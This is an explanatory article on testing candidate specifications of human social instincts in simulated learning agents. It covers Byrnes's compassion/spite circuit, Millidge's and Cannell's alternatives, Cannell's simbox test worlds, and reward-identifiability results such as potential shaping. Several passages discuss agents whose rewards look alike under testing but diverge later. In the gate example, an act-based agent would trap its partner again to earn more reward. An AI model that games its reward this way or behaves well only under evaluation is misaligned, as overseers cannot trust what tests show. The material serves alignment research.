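# Rival specifications of human social instincts that behave alike in simulation

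## What a social-instinct specification is and how a simulation would test it

People care how others feel, want others to think well of them, and mostly follow the norms of their groups. Upbringing and culture account for much of this, but some of it probably rests on innate circuitry, as hunger and pain do. A social-instinct specification is a precise description of that circuitry, at the level of pseudocode (program logic written in near-English), that states which social situations lead to which rewards and reactions. No one has a complete specification yet, but there are a number of partial proposals, or candidates. One way to test a candidate is to build it into a simulated learning agent, let the agent grow up among others, and observe how it behaves.

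The project is as much AI safety research as neuroscience. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do everything human intelligence can do. His main paper on the innate social circuits is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), a preprint whose third version appeared in May 2026.

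### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem comprises the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas. In his account, it starts out more or less random, like an untrained neural network, and learns everything it knows within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific logic set by the genome, including innate drives such as those that make eating when hungry good and pain bad. Byrnes also traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness to this subsystem.

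This division is a contested hypothesis. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists who takes which side, though he admits the list is a caricature. Connectionist neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of the hypothesis. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, since they think it comes with specialized innate modules. If they are right, some social instincts may be in the cortex, and a specification confined to the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave those out.

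Adam Marblestone, a sympathetic outsider writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this complexity if evolution had put its species-specific rules there. Other laboratories have traced mouse hypothalamic circuits that make isolation aversive and that gate mating. These findings support the general picture of elaborate innate machinery below the cortex, but they do not identify a specific rule for human compassion, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

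Byrnes describes the two-part division as "rock-solid" in his mind, but the particular social circuits as much newer, speculative and "oversimplified at best". A simulation would therefore test candidates from the part of the theory he is least sure of.

### Why pseudocode

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a future AI that runs learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Byrnes argues that the source code of such a system would have a slot for a reward function, and that the programmers could put anything they liked into it. Learning alone would not make up for a missing reward function. If someone set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, to always be zero, the program would emit random outputs forever; in Byrnes's words, "it won't start fighting for justice". So a programmer who wants an AGI that cares about people has to express that aim as a reward function in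 code, and can't just write "compassion". The human circuits are the one known example of machinery that sometimes makes an agent care about others.

Social instincts are hard to specify because of what Byrnes, following an older term from cognitive science, calls the symbol grounding problem. Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. Your understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in a learned model of the world, and the genome could not have specified in advance which neurons would carry it. Yet the pattern triggers an innate reaction. A full specification has to explain how the learned concept activates the innate circuit.

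*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an earlier post by Byrnes that he last revised in 2025, outlines the form an answer might take. The circuit would receive the person's own bodily state, a brief involuntary echo of what somebody else seems to be feeling, some information about who that somebody is (how much one likes them, for instance), and simple sensory cues, such as whether a human being is in view. It would put out rewards, other feelings, and training signals for the parts of the brain that learn to predict such reactions. Byrnes's example, which he calls massively oversimplified, is envy: if I am not happy and become aware that someone else is, issue a negative reward. As code that might read:

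```
if my_happiness <= 0 and other_seems_happy > 0:
    reward = -1
```

Byrnes's sentence does not include the thresholds or the −1. A researcher has to choose them, and also decide whether the penalty should grow with the other person's happiness, whether it applies to strangers, and whether it fades. Two researchers can therefore agree entirely on an English description of envy and still write different candidates.

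Byrnes says a good answer should be pseudocode that fits observed behavior (including everyday experience), makes evolutionary sense, and comes with an account of how neurons carry it out. A behavioral test in simulation directly checks only the first of these conditions.

### An agent, a partner and a gate

The terms used below come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward. A very small world is enough to introduce them.

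An agent stands next to a gate, and its partner is stuck on the other side. At each time step the agent can either push the gate or wait. A push opens the gate with probability 0.8, and once the gate is open the partner stays free. Waiting changes nothing. These probabilities are the transition dynamics, which give the chance of each outcome for each situation and action. They are part of the world and don't depend on what the agent wants.

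The reward function assigns a number to each event. Suppose each push subtracts 2 points for effort, and each step that begins with the partner free adds 1 point. The added point is a crude sympathy reward, meaning reward for another's apparent well-being. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, for instance "push while the partner is stuck, otherwise wait". The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase total reward.

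Total reward needs one more number. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a partner who is free from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. Write V for the value of pushing until the gate opens. Then V = −2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), which gives V ≈ 6.3. Waiting forever is worth 0, so the agent pushes.

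If γ is instead 0.5 and nothing else changes, a free partner is worth only 2 points, V drops to about −1.3, and the agent waits. If γ stays at 0.9 but the gate sticks, so that a push works one time in ten, V is about −5.8 and the agent also waits. An observer who only sees an agent ignoring its partner cannot tell whether the agent lacks sympathy, discounts the future steeply or faces a gate that sticks. Behavior depends on the reward function, the discount factor and the transition dynamics together, and a social-instinct specification mainly describes the reward function.

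### The test loop

To test a candidate specification, the experimenter writes it out in full, including its numerical values, and uses it as all or part of a learning agent's reward function. The experimenter must also make many choices unrelated to social instincts, including the learning algorithm, the network size, and the agent's senses, body, and other drives. These choices need to be the same for all rival candidates, since otherwise a difference in behavior might come from the learner rather than the specification.

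A simulation program already stores a number for how well each agent is doing, and the experimenter can feed that number directly into the circuit, a shortcut that no brain has. An agent that gets its information this way doesn't have to solve the symbol grounding problem, so its good behavior is not evidence that the same circuit would work on learned concepts.

Next the agent grows up among others, which may be copies of itself, agents with rival specifications, or scripted characters. The same reward function can produce different behavior depending on this upbringing. Byrnes suggests, for example, that a single circuit could leave one person driven mostly by compassion and another mostly by the wish for admiration, depending on which situations tend to trigger it. The upbringing is therefore part of the test, and a result from one upbringing may not hold for another.

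The experimenter records whom the agents help, how much they give up to do so, how they divide food, and whether they keep promises when no one is watching. Finally, the experimenter compares their behavior with that of agents that carry rival candidates and with that of people. After any of these comparisons, the experimenter may revise the circuit and return to the first step.

### Cannell's simbox

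The most ambitious version of this loop is the simbox, short for simulation sandbox, which Jacob Cannell proposed in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a closed simulated world for testing how an agent design performs in a complex environment with a mix of other agents. Designs are evaluated on general capability and on altruism, by which Cannell means how far an agent acts to further others' values or their power to pursue them.

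Cannell imagines a range of such worlds. The simplest is a text adventure run by a language model, in which agents type commands and read descriptions. More complex worlds resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most complex are rich fantasy settings in which magic stands in for technology, so that an agent's skill with magic indicates how inventive it would be in a technological world. Panels of human judges watch the agents and score their altruism, and narrow AI systems learn to predict the scores so that the method can scale up. The most promising designs face a final test, in which one agent gains decisive power over its world and must choose whether to die to revive and permanently empower all the others, or to keep that power to their detriment. Cannell adds another check, in which the experimenters could take the losing agents out of several finished worlds and let them choose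 which winner's world to be revived in.

Much of the design is meant to keep the agents from knowing that they are in a test. They grow up without words for computers or simulations, and experimenters can observe their world without letting outside information in. Cannell also worries that religion could confound the test. An agent that expects to be rewarded after death for good conduct has a selfish reason to behave well, so the experimenters couldn't tell whether its kindness was altruistic. The worlds therefore need belief systems without a moral afterlife, or with one that rewards something unrelated to altruism.

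The judges may also read the agents' thoughts, which would give them far more evidence than behavior alone. But Cannell concedes that inspecting every important decision in detail may be too expensive, and he gives this as his reason for designing the worlds so carefully. Limited computing power also restricts how varied the agents can be. In 2022 Cannell estimated that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once only if the agents shared most of their memories and skills. Agents that similar would test a social instinct against only a narrow range of the individuals it has to cope with.

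Cannell designed the simbox to find agents that are altruistic enough, and an altruism score can do that. But two candidates may get the same score for different reasons, so an experimenter who wants to know which circuit is the human one, or which is safe to build on, has to compare their behavior in more detail.

### When two candidates count as behaving alike

Let E stand for the whole test environment: the simulated world with its transition dynamics, the other agents, the upbringing, the length of the run, and a list of what the experimenter records. Cannell writes the other agents separately as Y; folding them into E is simpler here. Because the world and the learning process both involve chance, a candidate does not yield one fixed record of behavior. It yields a probability for each possible record. Call the probability of record h under candidate C, in environment E, P(h | C, E).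 Two candidates C₁ and C₂ are behaviorally indistinguishable in E if

P(h | C₁, E) = P(h | C₂, E) for every possible record h,

with the same learner carrying both.

The definition requires equal distributions, not just equal averages. One candidate might make every agent help on half of all occasions, while the other makes half its agents always help and the other half never help. The average is 50% in both cases, but tracking individual agents would immediately show the difference.

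The gate gives an example of full equality between the sympathy reward and an act-based reward, which rewards a helpful act whatever its result. Here the act-based reward is 4 points for each push while the partner is stuck, and nothing for the partner's freedom. Each push yields 2 points after the penalty for effort. With γ = 0.9, the best policy under either reward is to push at once while the partner is stuck and to wait afterwards. Once both agents have learned their best policies, we cannot tell them apart by their pushes and waits in this world. They become easy to tell apart if they can also close the gate on the partner again. The sympathetic agent gains nothing by doing so, but the act-based agent can earn more reward by trapping the partner and helping again. Full equality is therefore meaningful only for a stated environment E.

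If two candidates produce exactly the same behavior in a simulation, no number of runs can distinguish them, a problem statisticians call a failure of identifiability. Much more often, any difference between them is smaller than the measurement error. Suppose agents with one candidate help in 80% of runs and agents with the other in 82%. With 100 runs of each, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about 5.5 percentage points, which is enough to hide the real one. Detecting it reliably, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, takes roughly 6,000 independent runs per candidate. This takes little computation for a gate and a partner but a great deal for a simulated society, where agents that grew up together do not count as independent runs. In practice, "the two behaved the same" nearly always means that nobody found a difference in the runs they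 were able to do.

A candidate can be compared with another candidate, with human beings, or with its own behavior outside the simulation. When two candidates are compared, both run in the same E with the same learner, so the definition applies as it stands. The comparison with human beings is looser because no one has raised a person inside E. The human data come from other bodies, childhoods and situations, and someone has to decide which human behavior corresponds to which simulated behavior. A candidate's behavior outside the simulation can't be recorded until someone deploys the agent, and researchers disagree about how much a sandbox can establish in advance. Success in one comparison does not guarantee success in the others. Two candidates can match each other perfectly and both be poor models of people, and a candidate that closely resembles people in E may stop doing so elsewhere.

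Suppose two candidates behave alike in every test environment that is practical to build, and both look reasonably human. One may be the agent that wants its partner free, and the other the agent that would shut the gate again if it could. Why do such different circuits produce the same behavior? How much does their resemblance to people count in favor of either? What further evidence could distinguish them before one is put into a machine that acts outside the test?

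## Rival circuits proposed for the same social behavior

Byrnes has sketched a single circuit that he thinks underlies compassion, spite, and much of status-seeking and norm-following. Other researchers derive some of the same behavior from quite different mechanisms, and Byrnes points out simpler ways to get parts of it. Most of these proposals can explain why someone helps a friend in trouble. Their predictions differ in less ordinary cases, such as when the friend will never learn who helped, or when someone sees a sad-looking teddy bear.

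### The compassion / spite circuit

The circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* starts with a flag for "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Simple detectors in the brainstem turn the flag on when a person sees a face or a human gait, or hears a voice. The brain also learns which thoughts tend to come just before the flag turns on, and those thoughts can then turn it on by themselves, so the circuit also works when the person thinks of a friend in another city.

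The next step is a brief reading of the other person's feelings. A small learned predictor translates the cortex's pattern for "I feel pleased" or "I feel stressed" into a signal that the Steering Subsystem can use. This predictor learns only while people attend to their own bodies. When the flag turns on, that attention lapses for a fraction of a second. The cortex's models of feeling then settle on whatever feeling fits the other person, and the predictor, which isn't learning at that moment, sends the resulting signal to the Steering Subsystem. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the signal as information about somebody else.

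Suppose a man works for Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One predictor in his brain learns to predict his own stress when Zoe approaches. The compassion / spite circuit uses a different predictor, which responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. Byrnes thinks even "transient empathetic simulation" may be too grand a name for this response, which may be only a learned association between Zoe and a feeling. This mechanism also limits what social instincts can respond to. For example, the man's innate circuitry can't react directly to Zoe looking at a saxophone, because the genome contains no category for saxophones.

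A friend-or-enemy parameter then sets the sign of the agent's reaction. When it is positive, the agent finds another person's apparent pleasure rewarding and their displeasure unpleasant, which produces compassion. A negative value reverses both reactions and produces spite. A brief jump in the agent's own physiological arousal scales the result according to how much seems to be at stake in dealing with this person. For example, Byrnes feels warmly toward both his neighbor and his boss, but reacts more strongly to what his boss seems to feel.

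Byrnes presents all this in diagrams and prose. A paraphrase as a formula would be

reward = T × A × F × P

where T is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off, A is arousal (zero or more), F runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and P runs from −1 for apparent misery to +1 for apparent delight. Take a friend with F = 0.5 who seems miserable, with P = −0.8. At A = 1 the reward is −0.4, and at A = 2, for someone who matters more, it is −0.8. For an enemy with F = −0.5 the same misery yields +0.4.

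The ranges and the plain multiplication are part of the paraphrase. The formula leaves out Byrnes's suspicion that very high arousal can be unpleasant whatever the other person feels. He leaves open how the brain computes F, but mentions as one possibility that people who bring good things, such as food, drift toward "friend".

### How the same circuit could make people want to be liked

Byrnes derives a drive to be liked from the formula, even though it doesn't refer to what others think of the agent. He does this by asking when the circuit fires most strongly, such as during eye contact, for which he thinks the brainstem has an innate detector, or when somebody walks up and says "hey". At these moments the other person is thinking about the agent, so the circuit responds to how that person feels while doing so. An agent repeatedly rewarded at such moments learns to want people to feel good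 about it in particular.

Byrnes gives the example of Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a person at the edge of her vision or a voice across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact. Nearly all her social reward comes from other people's attention to her, so she comes to care more about admiration than about how others are doing. He tentatively suggests that many autistic people show the reverse pattern, responding readily to people in the background but finding eye contact overwhelming and avoiding it.

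In a simulation of the circuit, a drive to be liked may never develop if the agents register everyone nearby equally and cannot make eye contact. The experimenter would then see only sympathy and might wrongly conclude that the circuit cannot produce status-seeking.

Byrnes used to think this drive makes people want approval from those they like or admire. He now thinks it makes them want approval from those with whom interactions feel important, whether or not they admire them. His nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but barely cared about that of a four-year-old who idolized him. Both versions fit this example, since children tend to admire their parents and also depend on them. Byrnes concedes that the two theories' predictions overlap, because admiring someone tends to make interactions with them feel more important. He prefers the newer theory because people can be anxious for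 approval from a boss they only mildly like.

### Four reward streams and the number of circuits

In a follow-up post, *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams, based on whether the agent regards the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the agent.

| | The other person is thinking about the agent | The other person is not |
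|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval reward | Sympathy reward |
| **Enemy** | Provocation reward | Schadenfreude reward |

Sympathy reward makes people want their friends to be happy. Approval reward makes them want their friends to like them, and to credit them for help rather than blame them for harm. Schadenfreude reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and provocation reward makes people want to pick fights with their enemies. In this account, the brain has one circuit for all four, and the names describe groups of situations in a person's life.

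But Byrnes grants that there could equally well have been "two or three or seven different circuits" for the behavior he attributes to this one. Behavior alone might not show how many there are. Suppose one programmer writes the single circuit, and another writes two, one active only when the partner is thinking about the agent and the other only when the partner is not. If both of the second programmer's circuits use the formula above, the agent gets the same total reward on every occasion as it would from the single circuit, so it learns to do the same things.

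The two designs respond differently to damage. Damage to the single circuit weakens both sympathy and approval, whereas damage to one of two circuits can spare the other. If compassion and the wish for admiration share a circuit, they might also be expected to rise and fall together from person to person. Byrnes's impression is that they vary somewhat independently, and he uses cases like Phoebe's to reconcile this with a single circuit. His explanation may be right, but it means that a weak correlation is no longer much evidence against the single-circuit design.

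### A happy squeak, envy and guilt

Rats sometimes help other rats, and Byrnes grants that they may do so without reading the others' feelings. Perhaps a rat squeaks in a certain way when it is happy, and other rats find the squeak innately rewarding. An agent with this reward would learn to do whatever makes its companions squeak happily, which would often mean helping them. The human equivalent might be an innate reward for hearing laughter or seeing a smile.

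The squeak rule is much simpler than the compassion / spite circuit, and it avoids the symbol grounding problem because a sound detector can be innate. In some simulations the two would give the same rewards. Suppose the experimenter passes each partner's stored happiness number straight to the agent, every partner is a friend, and arousal never varies. The circuit then reduces to "reward = partner's happiness", and so does a squeak rule in which louder squeaks mean more happiness and distress calls count as negative. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to include cases where the sound doesn't match the feeling, such as a recorded squeak or a partner who is happy but silent.

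Byrnes has similarly simplified his account of envy. The pseudocode in the previous section gave the agent a negative reward when it was unhappy and someone else seemed happy. In a comment under *Social drives 1*, he writes that he stopped regarding envy as a social instinct around 2023. He now attributes it to a general frustration at wanting something vivid and out of reach. A child who sees Sally with a juice box is unhappy because it reminds him of the juice he can't have. During a juice shortage, his own lunch bag would upset him for the same reason. Both rules predict that the child will sulk next to Sally, but if she were happily drinking something he hates, only the old rule would predict sulking.

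A reader objected that people feel guilty even when they are confident that nobody will know, which looks more like a penalty for the act itself than like approval reward. Byrnes replied that a person can consciously believe that nobody will find out and still viscerally feel some of what they would feel if they were found out. He called many of his answers in that exchange low-confidence brainstorming. If he is right, approval reward can look like an act-based penalty, at least until the person has gotten away with enough misdeeds for the feeling to fade.

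### Empathy as a by-product of learning

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that basic empathy needs no dedicated circuit. An animal experiences reward in only a tiny fraction of the situations it could be in, so to plan, it needs a reward model, a learned function that estimates the reward of situations it has only imagined. This function takes as input the brain's internal description of a situation. Millidge suggests that the descriptions of "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" have much in common, so the reward model may respond to both.

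This could happen in a toy model whose internal description has two features, "someone is eating chocolate" and "it is me". An agent that has only seen itself eat chocolate has always encountered the two together, with a reward of 1, so its experience doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them. If the reward model assigns 0.5 to each feature, the agent's own chocolate gets the correct total of 1, and somebody else's gets 0.5. The agent now has a reason to give others chocolate, though its innate reward function is entirely selfish.

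Millidge adds a second, older mechanism for flinching when someone else gets hurt. A separate set of learned predictors, centered on the amygdala, prepares the body for pain and may also respond to another's pain as if it were one's own. He predicts that empathy should vary continuously with similarity, and thinks people's stronger empathy for their own groups and for more closely related species supports this. He also expects essentially all mammals to show some empathy. His prediction about larger brains is less useful as a test, because he says more powerful models may extend empathy further but may also draw finer distinctions.

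Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that further learning would soon correct the mistake, since a person never tastes the chocolate someone else eats. In the discussion under his post, Millidge accepts that people often lose empathy with experience. He suggests that where empathy lasts, the brain may pass the signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issues a real reward or punishment.

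With that addition, Millidge's proposal looks a lot like the compassion / spite circuit, since both now multiply an apparent feeling by a friend-or-enemy sign. They still differ in what makes the response stronger. As described, Byrnes's circuit should react more to a powerful official from a foreign culture than to an unimportant stranger who closely resembles the agent, and Millidge's should do the reverse. In a village where the important people are also the ones most like the agent, an experimenter would have trouble telling the two circuits apart.

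### Status and altruism from empowerment

Cannell starts from the ability to influence the future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), defined an agent's empowerment as the information capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. Cannell prefers a variant that uses the later state of the world:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

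Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in the time allowed. The partner behind the gate has 1 bit of empowerment if it can reach only two places, and 3 bits if opening the gate lets it reach eight.

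In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Cannell argues that the human drives for power, knowledge, social status and fun are mostly subgoals or forms of empowerment. He includes status because much of a person's control over the future depends on other people. He exempts sexual attraction and the mechanisms of love and altruism. When Byrnes set out their differences in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Cannell inserted a reply that status drive is "not truly innate at all". In his view, the same general learning signal that teaches an infant to control its limbs also teaches it to control what its parents believe, because their beliefs also determine what happens to it.

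Byrnes disagrees. He points out that a person who is quick to anger may gain influence because others learn not to cross them, but needn't understand this and isn't angry for that reason. He also argues that if people sought status only because it is useful, it would be odd that some care about it so much more than others and that genes explain part of the difference. That is a fair point against pure learning, although genes could also affect how readily someone learns or how much they benefit from seeking status. Byrnes also expects a larger specification overall, with about 30 separate innate social reactions, and guesses that Cannell expects something like 5.

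For altruism, Cannell proposes a small change to the same design. A selfish agent predicts possible futures, finds itself in them, estimates its own empowerment there and plans to increase it. An altruistic agent does the same with the empowerment of others. *Learning to assist humans without inferring rewards* (2024) implements a version of this idea in an algorithm that trains assistants to help people reach a wide range of future states without working out what they want.

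Cannell concedes in his post that the selfish and altruistic agents will look very similar at first. Knowledge and resources help an agent whether it wants to empower itself or someone else, so both kinds start by acquiring them. When they diverge depends on how far ahead they plan. He adds that people may find it very hard to tell the two apart from what they say and do. Byrnes agrees on this point, writing in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that a thousand different reward functions could lead to a thousand wildly different sets of desires, and that the resulting agents "might all act the same for a while".

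An agent that empowers others differs from a sympathetic one in what it gives them. It would open the gate for a partner who is content where it is, and would have little to offer a grieving friend who already has every option. It would also prefer people to save rather than spend, because spending uses up options. Cannell accepts this last point and suggests adding a learned model of what people want in the short term.

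### Situations that separate the candidates

When a partner never notices the agent, the agent still gets sympathy reward, but the only approval reward it can get comes from imagining the partner's gratitude. An agent with the compassion / spite circuit might therefore help generously or hardly at all, depending on whether it grew up more like Phoebe or her opposite. An agent that wants only its own empowerment gains no reputation from secret help, so it should help only when the partner's recovery is useful to it in some other way. Cannell's altruist should help regardless. Cannell notes that some people even seem to pursue the goals of the dead.

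Teddy bears and animatronic robots are test cases for what each circuit treats as a social partner. *Social drives 1* lists strong concern for the suffering of teddy bears as a false positive of sympathy reward, and Byrnes says that even a simple animatronic robot gives him a visceral, and false, impression of agency. A squeak rule would ignore a silent bear and respond to any toy that played the right recording. In Millidge's account, concern should depend on how much the brain's description of the toy overlaps with its description of the self. A teddy bear can't act, so strictly speaking it has no empowerment to increase. But an agent that empowers others has to learn what counts as an agent, and Cannell allows that a broad enough concept could include animals and fictional beings.

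Any candidate that uses the agent's feelings as a template for its partner's has trouble when the two differ. Byrnes expects an inattentive person who would enjoy a situation to want others to be in it too. An agent with by-product empathy should make the same mistake and give chocolate to someone who hates it. The squeak rule would correct this quickly because the gift would produce no squeak.

The last situation is one where the agent can ignore another's suffering. Sympathy reward makes a friend's misery unpleasant, which gives the agent as much reason to look away as to help. People can avoid the displeasure by changing any factor in the formula. They can think about something else or stop seeing the sufferer as a person (T = 0), decide that he doesn't matter (lower A), start to regard him as an enemy (negative F), or persuade themselves that he is fine (higher P). Byrnes is more puzzled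 that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He explains this attention partly by approval reward, since people enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. A simulated agent that automatically perceives everyone near it cannot look away, so a test with such agents would not reveal this weakness.

In a comment under Cannell's post, Byrnes warns that an agent trained to find another person's helplessness unpleasant might avoid thinking about that person, or stop counting them among those it cares about. A reward for happy squeaks alone doesn't create this incentive, because it contains no penalty for misery. An agent that computes other people's empowerment directly from its predictions also gains nothing by ignoring them.

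In the table below, P marks a prediction by the researcher who proposed the candidate, and I marks an inference from how the candidate works.

| Candidate | Partner never notices the agent | Teddy bear or animatronic robot | Partner's feelings differ from the agent's | Suffering the agent can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion / spite circuit (Byrnes) | Helps more or less depending on upbringing (I) | May feel sympathy (P) | Offers what it would like itself, if inattentive (P) | Tempted to look away (P) |
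| Separate sympathy and approval circuits | Sympathy circuit still rewards helping (I) | May feel sympathy (I) | Same mistake as the single circuit (I) | Tempted, less so if others are watching (I) |
| Reward for a happy squeak | Helps if it can hear the partner (I) | Responds only to the right sound (I) | Learns what makes the partner squeak (I) | Nothing to escape from (I) |
| By-product empathy (Millidge) | Helps (I) | Concern depends on resemblance to itself (I) | Offers what it would like itself (I) | Tempted if the thought is unpleasant (I) |
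| Own empowerment (Cannell, for status) | Helps only if useful to itself (I) | No concern (I) | Learns the partner's tastes if useful (I) | Ignores it unless helping is useful (I) |
| Others' empowerment (Cannell, for altruism) | Helps (I) | Depends on what it recognizes as an agent (P) | Adds options, whatever the partner's tastes (P) | Gains nothing by looking away (I) |

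## Reward differences that a fixed environment hides

In the gate world, agents with a sympathy reward and agents with an act-based reward pushed and waited at exactly the same times. Researchers have studied the general problem of different rewards producing the same behavior since at least 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. They noted that more than one reward function usually fits the behavior. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because every policy is then optimal.

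An experimenter who tests candidates in simulation chooses a reward function and then watches how the agent behaves, which is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning. Both tasks are limited when different reward functions lead to the same policy, so theorems about which reward functions inverse reinforcement learning cannot tell apart also apply to candidates tested in simulation.

Ng and Russell described the ambiguity for agents that act optimally and whose reward depends only on their current situation. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to agents that make mistakes and to rewards that also depend on the action and its outcome. Social rewards often need this wider form because they can depend on outcomes, such as whether help relieved anybody. The theorems assume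 unlimited data and an agent that has finished learning.

### Scale and noise

Suppose helping brings a net reward of 0.6 and waiting brings nothing. An agent that always chooses the best action will help. It will also help if all its rewards are doubled, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the total for every policy and doesn't change their ranking. But doubling only the reward for a partner's relief, and not the rewards for hunger and effort, changes how much the agent will give up to help, which an experimenter can measure.

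An optimal agent's behavior shows little more than which actions are best. In the gate world, the act-based agent got 4 points for each push, but 3 points or 40 would have produced the same pushes. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in every world except one with a single situation and two actions, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

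Agents that sometimes err reveal more. A common model is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions more often but not always. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally from then on. The probability that it chooses a is

exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and nothing further at stake, an agent helps 65% of the time if helping brings 0.6, and 77% of the time if it brings 1.2. An observer has to know β to make use of this, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. In a simulation the experimenter sets β. For human beings nobody knows it, or even whether the formula applies.

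### Potential shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing behavior in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number to every situation. Potential shaping replaces the reward R for moving from situation s to situation s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. To see why this leaves the best policy in place, follow an agent through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the added terms come to

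[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks toward zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's total by Φ(s₀), so the best policy is still the best. A Boltzmann-rational agent doesn't change its behavior either, because shaping lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in situation s, and the choice probabilities depend only on the differences in Q between actions.

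In the gate example, the sympathetic agent got 1 point for each step that began with its partner free, and γ was 0.9. If Φ is 10 when the partner is free and 0 when it is stuck, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on the step when the gate opens. On each later step that the partner stays free, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which cancels the original point. The shaped agent therefore gets 9 points for the rescue and none while the partner stays free afterward, but it behaves exactly like the original agent.

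These would be quite different innate circuits, because one responds to the partner's condition and the other to changes in it. They remain equivalent even if the gate can close again, provided the researcher applies the formula to that event too. A step on which a free partner gets trapped then brings 1 − 10 = −9 points. Without that penalty, the agent would shut the gate to open it again, as the act-based agent does.

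Potentials also have to be zero in any situation that ends the run. Otherwise γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent can gain by choosing how its life ends. For example, adding the same constant to every reward is potential shaping in a world that goes on forever, but if agents can die, a constant bonus gives them a reason to stay alive.

The proof holds for any transition probabilities, so shaped candidates behave alike whatever the dynamics, but it does depend on the discount factor γ. If γ falls to 0.5, the agent that gets 1 point per step of freedom stops pushing, as before. The agent that gets 9 points at the rescue keeps pushing, because pushing is still worth about 5.8 to it. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, as long as actions affect what happens next, any change in the discount factor gives some pairs of shaped rivals different best actions.

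### Redistribution over outcomes

When the same action can have several outcomes, an agent that maximizes expected reward responds only to their average. A researcher can therefore raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing behavior. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ only by redistribution if, for every situation s and action a,

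Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

where both sums run over the possible next situations s′. An outcome that never happens in the test world has probability zero, so its reward can be anything at all.

The definition of redistribution includes the transition probabilities, so redistribution hides a difference only while those probabilities stay the same. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that steps right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function might give 1 point for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonals on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for stepping right, −1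 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down, so the agent heads right under either one. If the grid stops being slippery, the diagonal moves disappear, and an agent with the second reward function goes left while an agent with the first still goes right.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions give a Boltzmann-rational agent the same policy if and only if some combination of shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. They prove the same for agents that get a bonus for varying their actions, another standard model of imperfect choice. Optimal agents also behave the same after any other change to the reward that keeps the best actions best.

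| Change to the reward function | Same best actions in the test world | Same noisy choices in the test world | Still equivalent under new dynamics | Still equivalent under a new discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Yes | Only if β is adjusted | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Redistribution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
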